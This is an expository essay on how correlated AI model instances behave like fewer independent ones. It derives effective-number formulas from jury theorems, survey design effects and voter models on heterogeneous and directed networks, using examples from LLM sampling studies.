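# Do uneven networks make many AI instances behave like fewer?

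## What it means for many AI instances to count as few

An AI company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, called *instances*. Each instance has its own context (the instructions, messages and documents it is working from), but it can share its weights (the numbers set by training) with thousands of other instances. Developers use many instances to serve the public, to divide up long jobs, and to answer the same question repeatedly and take a majority vote.

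Jury theorems, which go back to Condorcet in 1785, give conditions under which many voters together are right more often than a few. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, call them the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent of one another, and AI instances often are not.

We can measure how far a group of instances falls short of behaving like that many independent ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending it the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Suppose that 1,000 instances each receive the same borderline request and either help or refuse. A researcher repeats this with many different borderline requests and finds that each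 instance helps with half of them. If the instances decided independently, the share that helped would have a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across requests, so it would nearly always lie between 47% and 53%. If they always agreed, the share would be either 0% or 100% for each request, and the 1,000 would behave like one.

Most populations fall somewhere in between. The *effective number*, N_var, is the number of independent instances whose average would fluctuate as much as the actual population's average does.

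### From correlation to an effective number

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and every instance answers yes with probability p, then one answer has variance p(1 − p). The mean pairwise correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two instances' answers, averaged over all pairs. A pair's correlation is 0 if one answer carries no information about the other, and 1 if the two always match.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the N individual variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Those covariances average ρp(1 − p), so

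Variance of the sum = N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average:

Variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

An average of N_var independent answers has variance p(1 − p) / N_var. Setting the two equal gives

**N_var = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).**

If ρ is only 0.05, 1,000 instances count as 1,000 / 50.95, or 19.6. The share of yes answers now has a standard deviation of 11.3 percentage points, so 35% of the instances might help with one request and 65% with the next. Adding more instances barely changes this, because for large N the formula approaches 1/ρ, here 20, and never passes it. A hundred instances count as 16.8 and ten thousand as 19.96. Even ρ = 0.001, which is too small to notice by comparing two instances, cuts 1,000 to about 500.

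Survey statisticians have used the denominator for decades and call it the *design effect*, a term they owe to Leslie Kish. A pollster learns less from several people in one household than from the same number of strangers, because people in a household resemble one another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the same reasoning to repeated answers from one language model. They also show that when some pairs of answers are more correlated than others, the formula holds with the mean correlation, provided every answer has the same chance of success. That condition matters when a group mixes good and bad judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes an average of standardized errors, and gives the variance ratio for raw errors only if the judges' error variances are equal. Instances of one model under one prompt easily meet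 the condition, but instances with different roles or instructions may not.

### Correlated over what?

A correlation exists only over some set of occasions, and the choice of set can move the effective number from hundreds to two.

Suppose a model gets each question right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 10% of the time on the hard half. Two answers sampled for a given question are independent, so their correlation is zero. But if the question is picked at random and one answer is right, the question is probably easy, so the other answer is probably right too. The correlation is then the variance of the success rate across questions divided by s(1 − s), where s is the overall success rate. In this example it is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64. A thousand answers to one randomly picked question therefore count as 1,000 independent answers when estimating the success rate on that question,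 but as about 1.6 when estimating the success rate over the whole test.

Real logs look much like this. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. They estimate that the correlation between samples is about 0.0007 on a fixed problem and 0.40 across problems. At those correlations, 1,000 samples would count as roughly 590 and 2.5 independent samples, respectively. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, drew 32 answers per problem from each of three open models on grade-school mathematics. Across problems, the 32 answers count as 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones.

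Which kind of figure applies depends on the question. Each sample is nearly a fresh measurement of how often a model answers yes to a particular prompt, but if the question is whether yes is the right answer, the samples repeat the same model's view of the problem.

The philosopher Franz Dietrich found the same mistake in arguments about human juries in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (2008). Condorcet's conclusion requires that judges are usually right and that they vote independently, both over the same set of cases. The argument Dietrich reconstructs supports the first premise by considering many court cases, among which misleading ones are rare, and the second by considering a single case with its evidence held fixed. Each premise is reasonable over its own set of cases, but one of them fails when both must hold over the same set.

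Some correlation is also welcome, because competent jurors tend to agree simply by each tracking the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use this point in *Independent Opinions?* against the most naive definition of independence. Researchers therefore usually correlate errors, or compare only items that have the same true answer. Zhang and Martinez (2025) took the second approach in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open models each judge ten times whether a response matched a reference answer, and computed the effective number of ratings separately for correct and incorrect responses, so that the gap between the two groups would not inflate the correlation. They calculated this from the ratio of the observed variance of the average to the variance expected under independence, without using pairwise correlations. Ten ratings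 were still equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the estimated ceiling on the effective number stayed below 2 for every model and prompt, but it reached 3.13 in one setting when the harder items were included.

An effective number is thus nearly meaningless without a stated source of variation. The source can be resampling on one prompt, changing the question, or the passage of time. Time is the natural choice when members of a population keep reacting to one another, as in the noisy voter model, where units copy their neighbours and sometimes change at random.

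### Copying and common causes

Two instances can give the same answer because one read the other's, or because something else influenced both. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish causal dependence (one opinion affects another) from probabilistic dependence (the opinions correlate). They connect the two with Hans Reichenbach's principle that phenomena which do not affect each other are independent once their common causes are held fixed. In their example, if sunshine makes every juror more lenient, one juror's vote of "innocent" raises the probability that another votes the same way, though neither has heard the other speak.

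Many shared influences can lead AI instances to the same error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, list shared pretraining data, shared biases from alignment training, and anchors in the prompt, and warn that these can lead a majority to the same faulty reasoning. Instances can be alike to different degrees. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes models with identical weights from models that only descend from the same pretraining run, and treats a shared memory bank as a separate matter. A retrieved document works like the evidence shared by a jury. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List treat the votes as depending on the truth only through that evidence, so misleading evidence misleads the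 whole jury, whatever its size.

The effective number does not reveal which route is at work. Consider two made-up populations of 1,000:

- In one, the instances never meet. On one question in twenty, all of them retrieve the same document and adopt its answer. On the other nineteen they answer independently. The mean correlation is 0.05, and N_var is 19.6.
- In the other there is no document, but the instances work in 20 teams of 50. In each team one leader answers independently and 49 members copy it. The average is really an average of 20 answers, so N_var is 20.

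Removing the document restores 1,000 independent answers in the first population but has no effect on the second. Cutting the links between instances restores them only in the second, so running the same instances without contact is a useful comparison. Adding instances that retrieve the same document leaves the first population's effective number below 20. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies only where ρ stays constant, and adding ten more teams with their own leaders raises the second population's effective number to 30 because the mean correlation falls as the population grows.

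The two routes overlap somewhat. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader. The leader's opinion is then a common cause of all the others. The routes still differ in feedback, because a leading instance may itself be copying others, while a document does not change in response to what its readers conclude.

### What a low effective number affects

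The loss is most obvious in voting, although the formula is exact only for an average. A majority vote depends on whether the average is above or below one half, and the loss there can be larger than the formula suggests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Yu and colleagues' work, solved about 79% of the problems per attempt. If 32 attempts were independent across problems, the majority would be right essentially always, but it was right 81.9% of the time.

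Simultaneous failure is the more worrying consequence, and N_var is a poor guide to how large that danger is. If every instance in the two made-up populations is wrong 1% of the time, all 1,000 instances with the shared document are wrong together on about one question in 2,000. For the teams to all be wrong together, 20 leaders would have to fail independently at once, which has a chance of one in 10⁴⁰. Yet the two populations have practically the same effective number. Assessing the worst case therefore requires knowing why the instances behave alike, or at least the whole distribution of how many fail together.

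A population that counts as few may also show a narrower range of behaviour, but this has to be measured separately because correlation does not capture it. In Bay and Yearick's logs, the draws on any one problem were nearly independent, yet the 256 answers to a problem typically amounted to about thirteen distinct ones when weighted by frequency.

Instances that behave alike can all behave well. If 1,000 instances all refuse to help with a bioweapon, they have acted as one in the way their developer wants. Correlation makes shared successes more common as well as shared failures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 items to nine different models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and all nine were right on 290. Correlation can even make a vote more accurate when the model voting is usually wrong. Mistral-7B, the weakest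 model in the test by Yu and colleagues, was right less than half the time per attempt, so a vote of 32 independent attempts would have been right on only 20.6% of problems, but the actual vote was right on 42.4%.

### Networks, degrees and hubs

Shared weights affect every instance in the same way, but copying depends on which instances can read which others. A *network* represents this as a set of nodes, here instances, and the links between them. Two linked nodes are *neighbours*, and we assume for now that each can influence the other. A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours, and the *mean degree* is the average over all nodes. A *hub* is a node whose degree is far above the mean.

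Anthropic's constitution describes a Claude instance that, as an orchestrator, sends instructions to its own subagents and may receive their outputs back. With nine subagents that do not communicate with each other, this network is a star of ten nodes with the orchestrator as its hub. The orchestrator has degree 9 and each subagent has degree 1, so the mean degree is 18 / 10 = 1.8.

*Degree heterogeneity*, κ, expresses how uneven the degrees are: it is their variance divided by the square of their mean. In the star the orchestrator lies 7.2 above the mean and each subagent 0.8 below it. The variance is (7.2² + 9 × 0.8²) / 10 = 5.76, and κ = 5.76 / 3.24, or about 1.78. Other ways of wiring up ten instances give quite different values:

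| Ten-node network | Degrees | Mean degree | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: each node has two neighbours | ten of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Complete: every node neighbours every other | ten of 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Wheel: a ring of nine around a hub | one of 9, nine of 3 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| Star: nine nodes whose only neighbour is the hub | one of 9, nine of 1 | 1.8 | 1.78 |

κ measures a network's unevenness, not its amount of contact. The complete network has five times as many links as the star, but its κ is zero. The wheel's hub has as many neighbours as the star's, but it stands out less because the wheel's other nodes also have links among themselves. κ describes only the links. If the subagents in the star ignore what they receive, and nothing else makes them alike, κ is unchanged but the ten instances still count as ten.

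## How uneven networks shrink a population that copies its neighbours

An uneven network matters only if its nodes influence one another. The *voter model* gives a very simple rule for how they do this. Every node is in state 0 or state 1, which could stand for refusing a request and helping with it. At each step, a randomly chosen node adopts the state of a random neighbour. In a network of N nodes, N steps make one round, in which each node updates once on average. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, describes such voters as having no self-confidence. Redner also warns that nobody has calibrated the model's more realistic extensions on social data, and that without this they might be only instructive theoretical games.

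### Copying without noise

In a finite connected population, nodes that copy their neighbours always end up agreeing, after which copying cannot change anything. The population then counts as one node, whatever its network. The network affects how long agreement takes and which nodes most influence the outcome.

In a complete network that starts evenly split, consensus takes N × ln 2 rounds on average, or 693 rounds for 1,000 nodes. In 2005 Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, showed that on an uneven network a smaller number takes the place of N:

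**N_eff = N μ₁² / μ₂,**

where μ₁ is the mean degree and μ₂ is the mean of the squared degrees. Since μ₂ = μ₁²(1 + κ), this is the same as N / (1 + κ). We will call it the *degree-based effective size*. It equals N when all degrees are equal, and for the ten-node star, with its κ of 1.78, it is 3.6.

To see why hubs have this effect, suppose a hub with 100 neighbours is linked to a node with two. When the small node updates, it copies the hub half the time, but when the hub updates, it copies the small node only one time in a hundred. If the two disagree, the small node is therefore fifty times as likely to switch to the hub's state as the hub is to switch to the small node's. As a result, the unweighted share of nodes in state 1 drifts towards the share among the hubs.

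The drift disappears if we count each node in proportion to its degree. A change in the hub is fifty times rarer than a change in the small node, but it now counts fifty times as much, so the two effects cancel. The *degree-weighted share* of nodes in state 1 therefore stays constant on average, so its starting value is the probability that the population ends up entirely in state 1. In a star, the hub holds half of the link ends. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, point out that a hub in state 1 therefore has an even chance of converting all its leaves, however many there are.

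The degree-weighted share wanders at random, without drift, until it hits 0 or 1. How fast a random walk spreads depends on the average square of its steps. When a node of degree k changes state, the share moves by k / (Nμ₁), so each change at a hub with 100 times the degree of another node adds 10,000 times as much to the spread. Averaging the squared steps over all nodes gives the same rate of spread as in a complete network of N_eff nodes.

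The rest of the population quickly follows this walk. Within about a round, nodes of every degree have roughly the same share of 1s, and after that those shares drift together. Sood and colleagues show one run on a network of 200,000 nodes with a mean degree of 8 and a few very large hubs. All the high-degree nodes started in one state and all the others in the opposite one. The initial adjustment took 1.78 rounds, and consensus came after 1,742. A complete network of that size would need about 139,000 rounds on average from an even split.

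Large hubs also limit how much a population's effective size, N_eff, increases as the population grows. In many model networks, the fraction of nodes with degree k falls off as k^(−ν), and the biggest hub gets bigger as nodes join. For ν above 3, N_eff still grows in proportion to N. For ν between 2 and 3, it grows as N to the power (2ν − 4)/(ν − 1). At ν = 2.5 that power is 2/3, so a thousand times as many nodes give only a hundred times the effective size. Sood and Redner's simulations gave a power between 0.67 and 0.68 for ν = 2.5. The agreement was looser at ν = 2.7, where they predicted 0.82 and measured 0.77 to 0.79.

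### A star with 1,000 leaves

The formula for N_eff assumes that neighbours' degrees are uncorrelated, so a hub's neighbours are no more or less likely to be hubs than expected by chance. Moderate violations seem to matter little. When Sood and colleagues compared networks with and without such correlations, the consensus times differed by less than 15%. A star violates the assumption completely, because every leaf has the hub as its only neighbour.

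We can check the star against a separate result. Sood and Redner solved the model for two groups of n₁ and n₂ nodes, where each node is linked to every node in the other group and to none in its own. The effective size is 4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂). With 1,000 leaves and one hub, this is 4,000 / 1,001, or just under 4. The general formula gives the same figure, since the mean degree is 2,000 / 1,001 and the mean squared degree is 1,000. The two formulas agree for groups of any size.

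An effective size of 4 is only a rough guide here. It implies that an evenly split star reaches consensus in 4 × ln 2, or 2.8, rounds. But at least 500 leaves have to change state, so each must update at least once, and it takes 6.8 rounds on average for all 500 to be picked. The derivation treats the share of 1s in each group as varying smoothly, but in a group of one hub that share can only be 0 or 1. Still, consensus on a star takes a handful of rounds and adding leaves hardly delays it, whereas consensus on a complete network of the same size takes hundreds.

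### Adding random changes

Populations that always end in permanent agreement are not very realistic. In the *noisy voter model*, nodes also change state at random now and then, so consensus never lasts. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, write the rates at which a node switches as

- from 0 to 1: a + h × (share of its neighbours in state 1)
- from 1 to 0: a + h × (share of its neighbours in state 0)

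Here a is the noise rate and h is the copying rate. Only their ratio affects the long-run fluctuations, because doubling both just makes everything happen twice as fast. Random switching at rate a is equivalent to tossing a fair coin at rate 2a and adopting the result, since half of the tosses leave the node unchanged. The economist Alan Kirman used the same model to describe herding among traders, and Carro and colleagues count at least four fields whose researchers studied it largely unaware of one another's work.

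In a complete network, if a is below h/N, a large majority of the nodes almost always agree, and from time to time the whole population changes sides. A histogram of the share of nodes in state 1, taken over a long time, then has peaks at 0% and 100%. If a is above h/N, the histogram has a single peak at 50%. At the critical noise, a = h/N, the histogram is flat, meaning that every split is equally common.

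Artime, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Herding and idiosyncratic choices*, explain the two regimes as a contest between two effects. Random changes pull the population back towards an even split. Copying makes the split fluctuate, most strongly when the population is evenly divided and not at all when everyone agrees, so it tends to push the population out of the middle and leave it near one of the ends. (Their noise parameter is the probability that an update is random, which puts the critical value at 2/(N + 2), but this is the same point.)

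The threshold, a = h/N, is low. In a population of 1,000, a node at the threshold copies a thousand times for every random change it makes. For an infinite population the threshold is zero, and Artime and colleagues note that this remains true on uneven networks, according to both theory and simulation.

### How degrees enter the critical noise

Earlier theories of the noisy voter model on networks assumed that the share of 1s among a node's neighbours equals the share in the whole population. Under this *mean-field* assumption, the equations don't depend on how the nodes are linked, so the critical noise is h/N on every network. Carro and colleagues instead started from the covariances of pairs of nodes, which add up to the variance of the total number of 1s.

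In most models, an equation for pairs contains terms for triples, whose equations contain terms for groups of four, and so on. Here the switching rates are linear in the neighbours' states, so the equations for pairs involve nothing larger. Each node spends half its time in each state, which gives it a variance of 1/4. For two different nodes i and j, the long-run covariance σ_ij satisfies

σ_ij = [h / (2a + h)] × ½ × [the average of σ_mj over the neighbours m of i + the average of σ_im over the neighbours m of j].

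Whichever of the two nodes updated last either tossed a coin, which made it independent of the other node, or copied a neighbour and took on that neighbour's covariance with the other node. The factor h / (2a + h) in the equation is the fraction of updates that are copies.

This is exact on any network, but solving it requires knowing every link. Carro and colleagues therefore used the *annealed approximation*, which replaces the actual network with a complete one whose links have different strengths. The link between i and j has strength k_i k_j / (Nμ₁), which is approximately the chance that the two would be neighbours in a random network with the same degrees. With 2,500 nodes and a mean degree of 8, the strength is 0.125 for two nodes of degree 50 and 0.0008 for two nodes of degree 4.

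The replacement simplifies the problem because every node that copies now picks its source from the entire population, choosing node j with probability k_j / (Nμ₁). A hub with ten times the mean degree is ten times as likely to be picked as a node of average degree. The chance that two nodes pick the same source is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, which is exactly 1 / N_eff.

We can use this to get the result for weak noise without much algebra. Trace the states of two nodes back through the chain of copies that produced them. The two states must match if the chains meet at the same node before either of them reaches a coin toss, and otherwise they are independent. Chains meet at rate 2h / N_eff, because each one moves at rate h and has a 1 / N_eff chance of landing on the other. Coin tosses interrupt them at a combined rate of 4a. The correlation between two nodes is therefore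 about h / (h + 2aN_eff). Carro and colleagues obtained the equivalent expression for the variance by summing their covariance equations:

Variance of the number in state 1 ≈ (N²/4) × h(1 + κ) / [2aN + h(1 + κ)].

They then looked for the noise at which this equals the variance of a flat distribution, N(N + 2)/12. For a large population, the answer is

**a_c = (h/N)(1 + κ) = h / N_eff.**

An uneven network therefore needs more noise to break up its consensus, the same amount that a smaller population would need. Matching the variance of a flat distribution does not guarantee that the distribution is flat, but it was flat in the simulations.

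### What the simulations found

Carro and colleagues simulated three types of network with 2,500 nodes, a mean degree of 8 and h = 1:

- *Random* networks, in which any two nodes are equally likely to be neighbours, so the degrees vary little. κ is about 0.125.
- *Preferential-attachment* networks, which grow by adding nodes that tend to link to those that already have many links. This produces some large hubs.
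- *Two-degree* networks, in which about 9% of the nodes have degree 50 and all the others have degree 4. κ is 2.625.

The results are averages over 20 networks of each type, with ten runs of 50,000 time steps on each network. The critical noise was almost three times as high on the two-degree networks as on the random ones. The formula gives a ratio of 3.2, compared with 1 under the mean-field assumption. At any fixed amount of noise, the more uneven networks also fluctuated more. The older theory was reasonably accurate on random networks, where κ is small enough to ignore.

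The annealed approximation somewhat overstated the variance and the critical noise on all three network types. It was less accurate for the fraction of links whose two ends disagree, and was badly wrong at intermediate noise. One might expect this error, because the fraction is a local quantity and the approximation replaces a node's actual neighbours with a pool of the whole population.

Unevenness also affects how the population changes over time. If all nodes have equal degrees, the correlation between the share of 1s now and the share some time later decays as a single exponential. On an uneven network a second, faster exponential appears, because the plain share first moves towards the degree-weighted one. Carro and colleagues fitted both exponentials to a simulated two-degree network, using only the total number of nodes in state 1 and the size of the population. They estimated κ as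 2.539, and the true value was 2.625. So an observer could in principle estimate how uneven a network is without seeing any of its links, provided the population follows the model.

### Turning variances into effective numbers

Carro and colleagues report variances. Converting them to effective numbers is our own calculation. N independent nodes would give a variance of N/4, and N_var is N²/4 divided by the actual variance. For weak noise this gives

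**N_var ≈ 1 + 2aN_eff / h.**

At the critical noise, a = h / N_eff, the effective number is about 3, whether the population has a hundred nodes or a million. When the noise is lower, the effective number is between 1 and 3. An uneven network raises the critical noise but does not lower the effective number at that point.

N_eff depends only on the links, while N_var also depends on the noise. N_var is 1 on any connected network without noise, and rises to N on any network when noise is overwhelming, because nodes that always choose at random are independent no matter how many neighbours they have.

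For noise well above the critical level, the variance formula of Carro and colleagues becomes

N_var ≈ N / [1 + h/(2a) + h²κ / (2a(4a + h))].

The second term in the brackets comes from copying and is present even when all degrees are equal. The third comes from uneven degrees. If the noise rate and κ stay fixed, N_var grows in proportion to N. The ceiling of 1/ρ does not apply here, because any two nodes become less likely to trace back to the same source as the population grows.

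As an example, we use four networks from *Stochastic pair approximation treatment of the noisy voter model* (Peralta, Carro and colleagues, 2018). All have 2,500 nodes and a mean degree of 4. We set a = 0.1 and h = 1, so each node copies about ten times for every random change.

| Network | κ | N_eff | N_var from the strong-noise formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: every node has degree 4, with random links | 0 | 2,500 | 417 |
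| Random | 0.19 | 2,101 | 374 |
| Preferential attachment | 3.05 | 617 | 148 |
| Two-degree: 23/24 of nodes have degree 2, the rest 50 | 5.75 | 370 | 94 |

Copying alone causes much of the reduction, making 2,500 nodes behave like 417 on the regular network, which has no hubs. The most uneven network cuts this by a further factor of 4.4, to about 94. Someone who looked only at N_eff would conclude that the regular network had lost nothing and that the most uneven one behaved like 370 nodes.

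### Why N_eff cannot simply replace N

For the ordinary noisy voter model, Peralta and colleagues showed that replacing N with N_eff in the formulas for a complete network works for the degree-weighted average but can fail for the plain average. Researchers have often made this substitution. For example, Peralta, Carro and colleagues (2018), in *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model on complex networks*, used an effective size that falls with degree heterogeneity to describe a version of the model with nonlinear copying.

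Their method keeps more of the local structure than the annealed approximation does. They track how many nodes of each degree are in state 1 and how many links join nodes that disagree. They use the *pair approximation*, which assumes that a node's neighbours disagree with it independently of one another, each with the same probability.

The results depend on ξ, the fraction of links that would join disagreeing nodes in an infinitely large population. If states were assigned by coin toss, ξ would be 1/2. Copying makes it smaller, because a node that has just copied a neighbour agrees with it, and copying the same neighbour again changes nothing. The effective copying rate is 2hξ. For very weak noise and a mean degree of 4, ξ is 1/3, so the effective rate is two thirds of h.

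With this adjustment the degree-weighted average behaves just as the average of a complete network would, with N_eff in place of N and 2hξ in place of h. Its effective number is

N_w = (aN_eff + hξ) / (a + hξ).

The plain average follows a more complicated formula. Writing c for hξ, we can put the variance found by Peralta and colleagues (their equation 107) in the form

N / N_var = c²N / [(2a + c)(aN_eff + c)] + 2c / (2a + c) + aN_eff / (aN_eff + c).

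The first term represents swings that the whole population makes together, and unevenness acts almost entirely through this term. We can read the second term, which does not depend on how uneven the degrees are, as the contribution of nodes that have recently copied one another directly. When noise is strong, the last term is close to 1 and represents the nodes' independent coin tosses. The formula contains both N and N_eff, so substituting one for the other cannot reproduce it.

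We can see the difference by applying both formulas to the regular and two-degree networks in the table above, again with h = 1:

| Noise rate a | Regular network, plain average | Two-degree network, plain average | Two-degree network, degree-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 525 | 133 | 78 |
| 1 | 1,716 | 1,285 | 254 |
| 10 | 2,382 | 2,367 | 353 |

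In the two-degree network, the plain and degree-weighted averages have nearly the same effective number when noise is weak. As noise grows, the effective number of the plain average approaches 2,500, while that of the degree-weighted average approaches only 370, which is N_eff. This is because under strong noise most nodes' states come from their own last coin toss. The plain average counts all 2,500 tosses equally, but the degree-weighted average gives about half its weight to the 1/24 of nodes that have degree 50, so it fluctuates more even if the nodes are fully independent.

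For most questions about AI instances, such as what share of them helped with a request, the plain average is the relevant average. N_eff is 370 in every row for the two-degree network, but the network is equivalent to anywhere from 2 to nearly 2,400 independent nodes, depending on the row.

Peralta and colleagues also derived how far apart the two averages typically are. If we score the states as −1 and +1, the mean squared gap (equation 110) is

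(1 − N_eff/N) × [a / (a + hξ)] × (1/N_w).

The first factor is zero when all degrees are equal, because the two averages are then the same. The second is close to zero when noise is very weak compared with copying, so the gap is negligible near the critical noise and N_eff is safe to use there. For the two-degree network at a = 0.1, the typical gap is 42% of the standard deviation of the degree-weighted average, which is too large to ignore.

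The pair approximation lowers the critical noise as well. The new value (equation 108) is

a_c = (h / N_eff) × (μ₁ − 2) / (μ₁ − 1).

The extra factor is 2/3 at a mean degree of 4 and 6/7 at a mean degree of 8, and it approaches 1 for networks with many links per node. It is the same for all networks with a given mean degree, so the effect of unevenness that Carro and colleagues found remains. The correction is in the right direction to explain why they overestimated the critical noise. The factor also explains why the effective numbers at a = 0.1 are higher here than in the earlier table, at 525 instead of 417 for the regular network and 133 instead of 94 for the two-degree one.

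The fraction of links that join disagreeing nodes (equation 109) is about ξ(1 − 1/N_w). If noise is strong and the population is large, this is nearly ξ. As the noise goes to zero, N_w falls to 1 and disagreement vanishes. Peralta and colleagues' simulations closely matched all of these results on the regular, random, preferential-attachment and two-degree networks, both above and below the critical noise. The annealed approximation was less accurate for the variance and was qualitatively wrong for the fraction of disagreeing links.

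### Networks that degrees do not describe

The formulas above use only the number of nodes and their degrees. This is enough if links are otherwise random, but two networks with identical degrees can behave quite differently. Peralta and colleagues showed this with two lattices of 2,500 nodes. In one, the nodes form a line and each is linked to the two nearest nodes on each side. The other is a square grid. Every node in both has degree 4, so κ is 0 and N_eff is 2,500, as for the regular network with random links.

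The pair approximation gave clearly wrong variances for both lattices, especially the line, and neither lattice had a critical point of the kind described above. If the noise rate falls in proportion to 1/N, the effective number stays constant on a network with random links but grows as the square root of N on the line.

This happens because a state can spread only from one place to the next. Nodes on a line form stretches that share a state, and neighbouring stretches often differ. A typical stretch is about √(h/a) nodes long, up to a constant factor. With a proportional to 1/N, this gives around √N stretches of √N nodes each, and their differences partly cancel in the average. Local spread also slows agreement when there is no noise. Sood and Redner cite consensus times that grow as N² on a line and N ln N on a grid, compared with N on lattices of three or more dimensions.

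Separate communities have a similar effect. Sood and colleagues ran the noiseless model on two groups of 10,000 nodes, with each node linked to all the others in its group. When each node also had 100 links to the other group, the two groups converged on a common share of 1s in about 100 rounds and reached consensus after 6,437 rounds. When each node had only one link to the other group, their shares of 1s changed almost independently. All nodes had nearly the same degree in both cases, so N_eff was about 20,000 each time and did not reflect the difference.

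## What changes when influence runs differently or instances share a cause

Hubs shrink the effective size of a population in the voter model because the node that updates selects which neighbor to copy. A different update rule can remove or reverse this effect on the same network with the same amount of copying.

### Who starts the exchange

In the *invasion process*, a random node copies its state to a random neighbour. In *link updating*, we pick a random link and toss a coin to decide which end copies the other. Both rules are equivalent to the voter model when every node has the same degree, but Sood and colleagues showed that they differ on uneven networks.

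In the voter model, the node with two neighbours is fifty times as likely to copy the hub with 100 neighbours as the hub is to copy it. In the invasion process, the small node sends its state to the hub half the time, while the hub sends its state to the small node only one time in a hundred, so the small node is fifty times as likely to overwrite the hub as the reverse. Under link updating, each is equally likely to change the other.

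Each rule keeps a different weighted share of 1s constant on average and has its own effective size. Here μ₋₁ is the mean of 1/k over all nodes. The last column uses the two-degree network from the previous section, which has a mean degree of 4.

| Rule | Weight of a node of degree k | Effective size | Two-degree network, N = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | k | Nμ₁² / μ₂ | 370 |
| Link updating | the same for all | N | 2,500 |
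| Invasion process | 1/k | Nμ₁μ₋₁ | 4,800 |

The product μ₁μ₋₁ is never below 1, so unevenness can only delay agreement in the invasion process. The 4,800 means that the network of 2,500 instances takes as long to agree as a complete network of 4,800 nodes, not that it contains more than 2,500 independent instances.

The star shows how far apart the rules can be. A hub that disagrees with its 1,000 leaves has an even chance of converting them all in the voter model, but only about one chance in a million in the invasion process. Agreement is also very slow in the invasion process, because leaves change only when the hub is picked, and then only one at a time. We estimate that an evenly split star needs about 693,000 rounds, compared with a handful in the voter model. (The formula in the table would suggest about 1,400, but like the one for N_eff it does not allow for a star's correlated degrees.)

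*Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks* (Moretti, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2012) gives one formula that covers all three rules, as well as voters who prefer some neighbours to others. If nodes in the two-degree network copy neighbours with probability proportional to the neighbour's degree, the effective size drops from 370 to 112. If the probability is inversely proportional to degree, the effective size returns to 2,500. A feed that promotes popular accounts can therefore affect the effective size as much as the network itself does.

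### Being read and reading

Links between AI instances often run one way, since one instance can read another's posts without being read in return. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025) studied the voter model on random networks of this kind in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*. A node's *out-degree* is the number of nodes it reads and can copy, and its *in-degree* is the number that read and can copy it.

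They found that in-degrees determine how consensus time grows with network size. To leading order, the effective size follows the formula for N_eff, with in-degree in place of degree. Out-degrees change only a constant factor. An earlier proof covers networks whose degrees stay bounded as the network grows. For networks with ever larger hubs, the full formula is a conjecture, but it agreed well with simulations of up to 3,000 nodes.

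We can see the asymmetry by applying their formula to 2,500 nodes with a mean degree of 4:

| Who reads whom | Effective size |
|---|---|
| Every node reads 4 others and has 4 readers | 2,887 |
| Every node has 4 readers, but 1/24 of nodes read 50 others and the rest read 2 | 2,404 |
| Every node reads 4 others, but 1/24 of nodes have 50 readers and the rest have 2 | 333 |

The effective size falls by almost 90% when many instances read the same few, but it barely changes when a few instances read a lot.

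An agent that reads others' posts and sometimes adopts what it finds resembles a voter on a directed network. The reader starts the exchange, and an author's total influence grows with the number of readers. The invasion process better fits agents that send private messages to one contact at a time, because a sender with many contacts reaches each of them less often. An orchestrator that sends the same instruction to all its subagents at once also starts the exchange, but it is closer to a widely read author because its influence grows with its audience.

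### Documents and agents that never change

Physicists use the term *zealot* for a node that others copy but that never changes its own state. A fixed document is one, and so is an agent whose instructions prevent it from changing its answer.

Pymar and Rivera (2021), in *On the stationary distribution of the noisy voter model*, represent the model's noise as two zealots, extra nodes that never change state. One is always in state 0 and the other always in state 1. Choosing a state by coin toss is exactly equivalent to copying one of the two zealots with equal probability. Random changes therefore have the same effect as two contradictory documents that every instance can read.

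On a complete network, zealots also determine the correlation between voters. Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama (2018), in *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution*, consider voters who copy either one another or θ zealots, who never change their vote. If a voter is equally likely to copy each zealot and each peer, and there is no other noise, the correlation between two voters over time is 1/(θ + 1). Suppose the zealots are ten documents, seven of which answer yes and three no. The average share of yes is then 70%, and the population never counts as more than 11 independent instances, however many join. This limit exists because a larger population spends a smaller share of its reading on the documents. If that share stays fixed, θ grows with the population and there is no limit.

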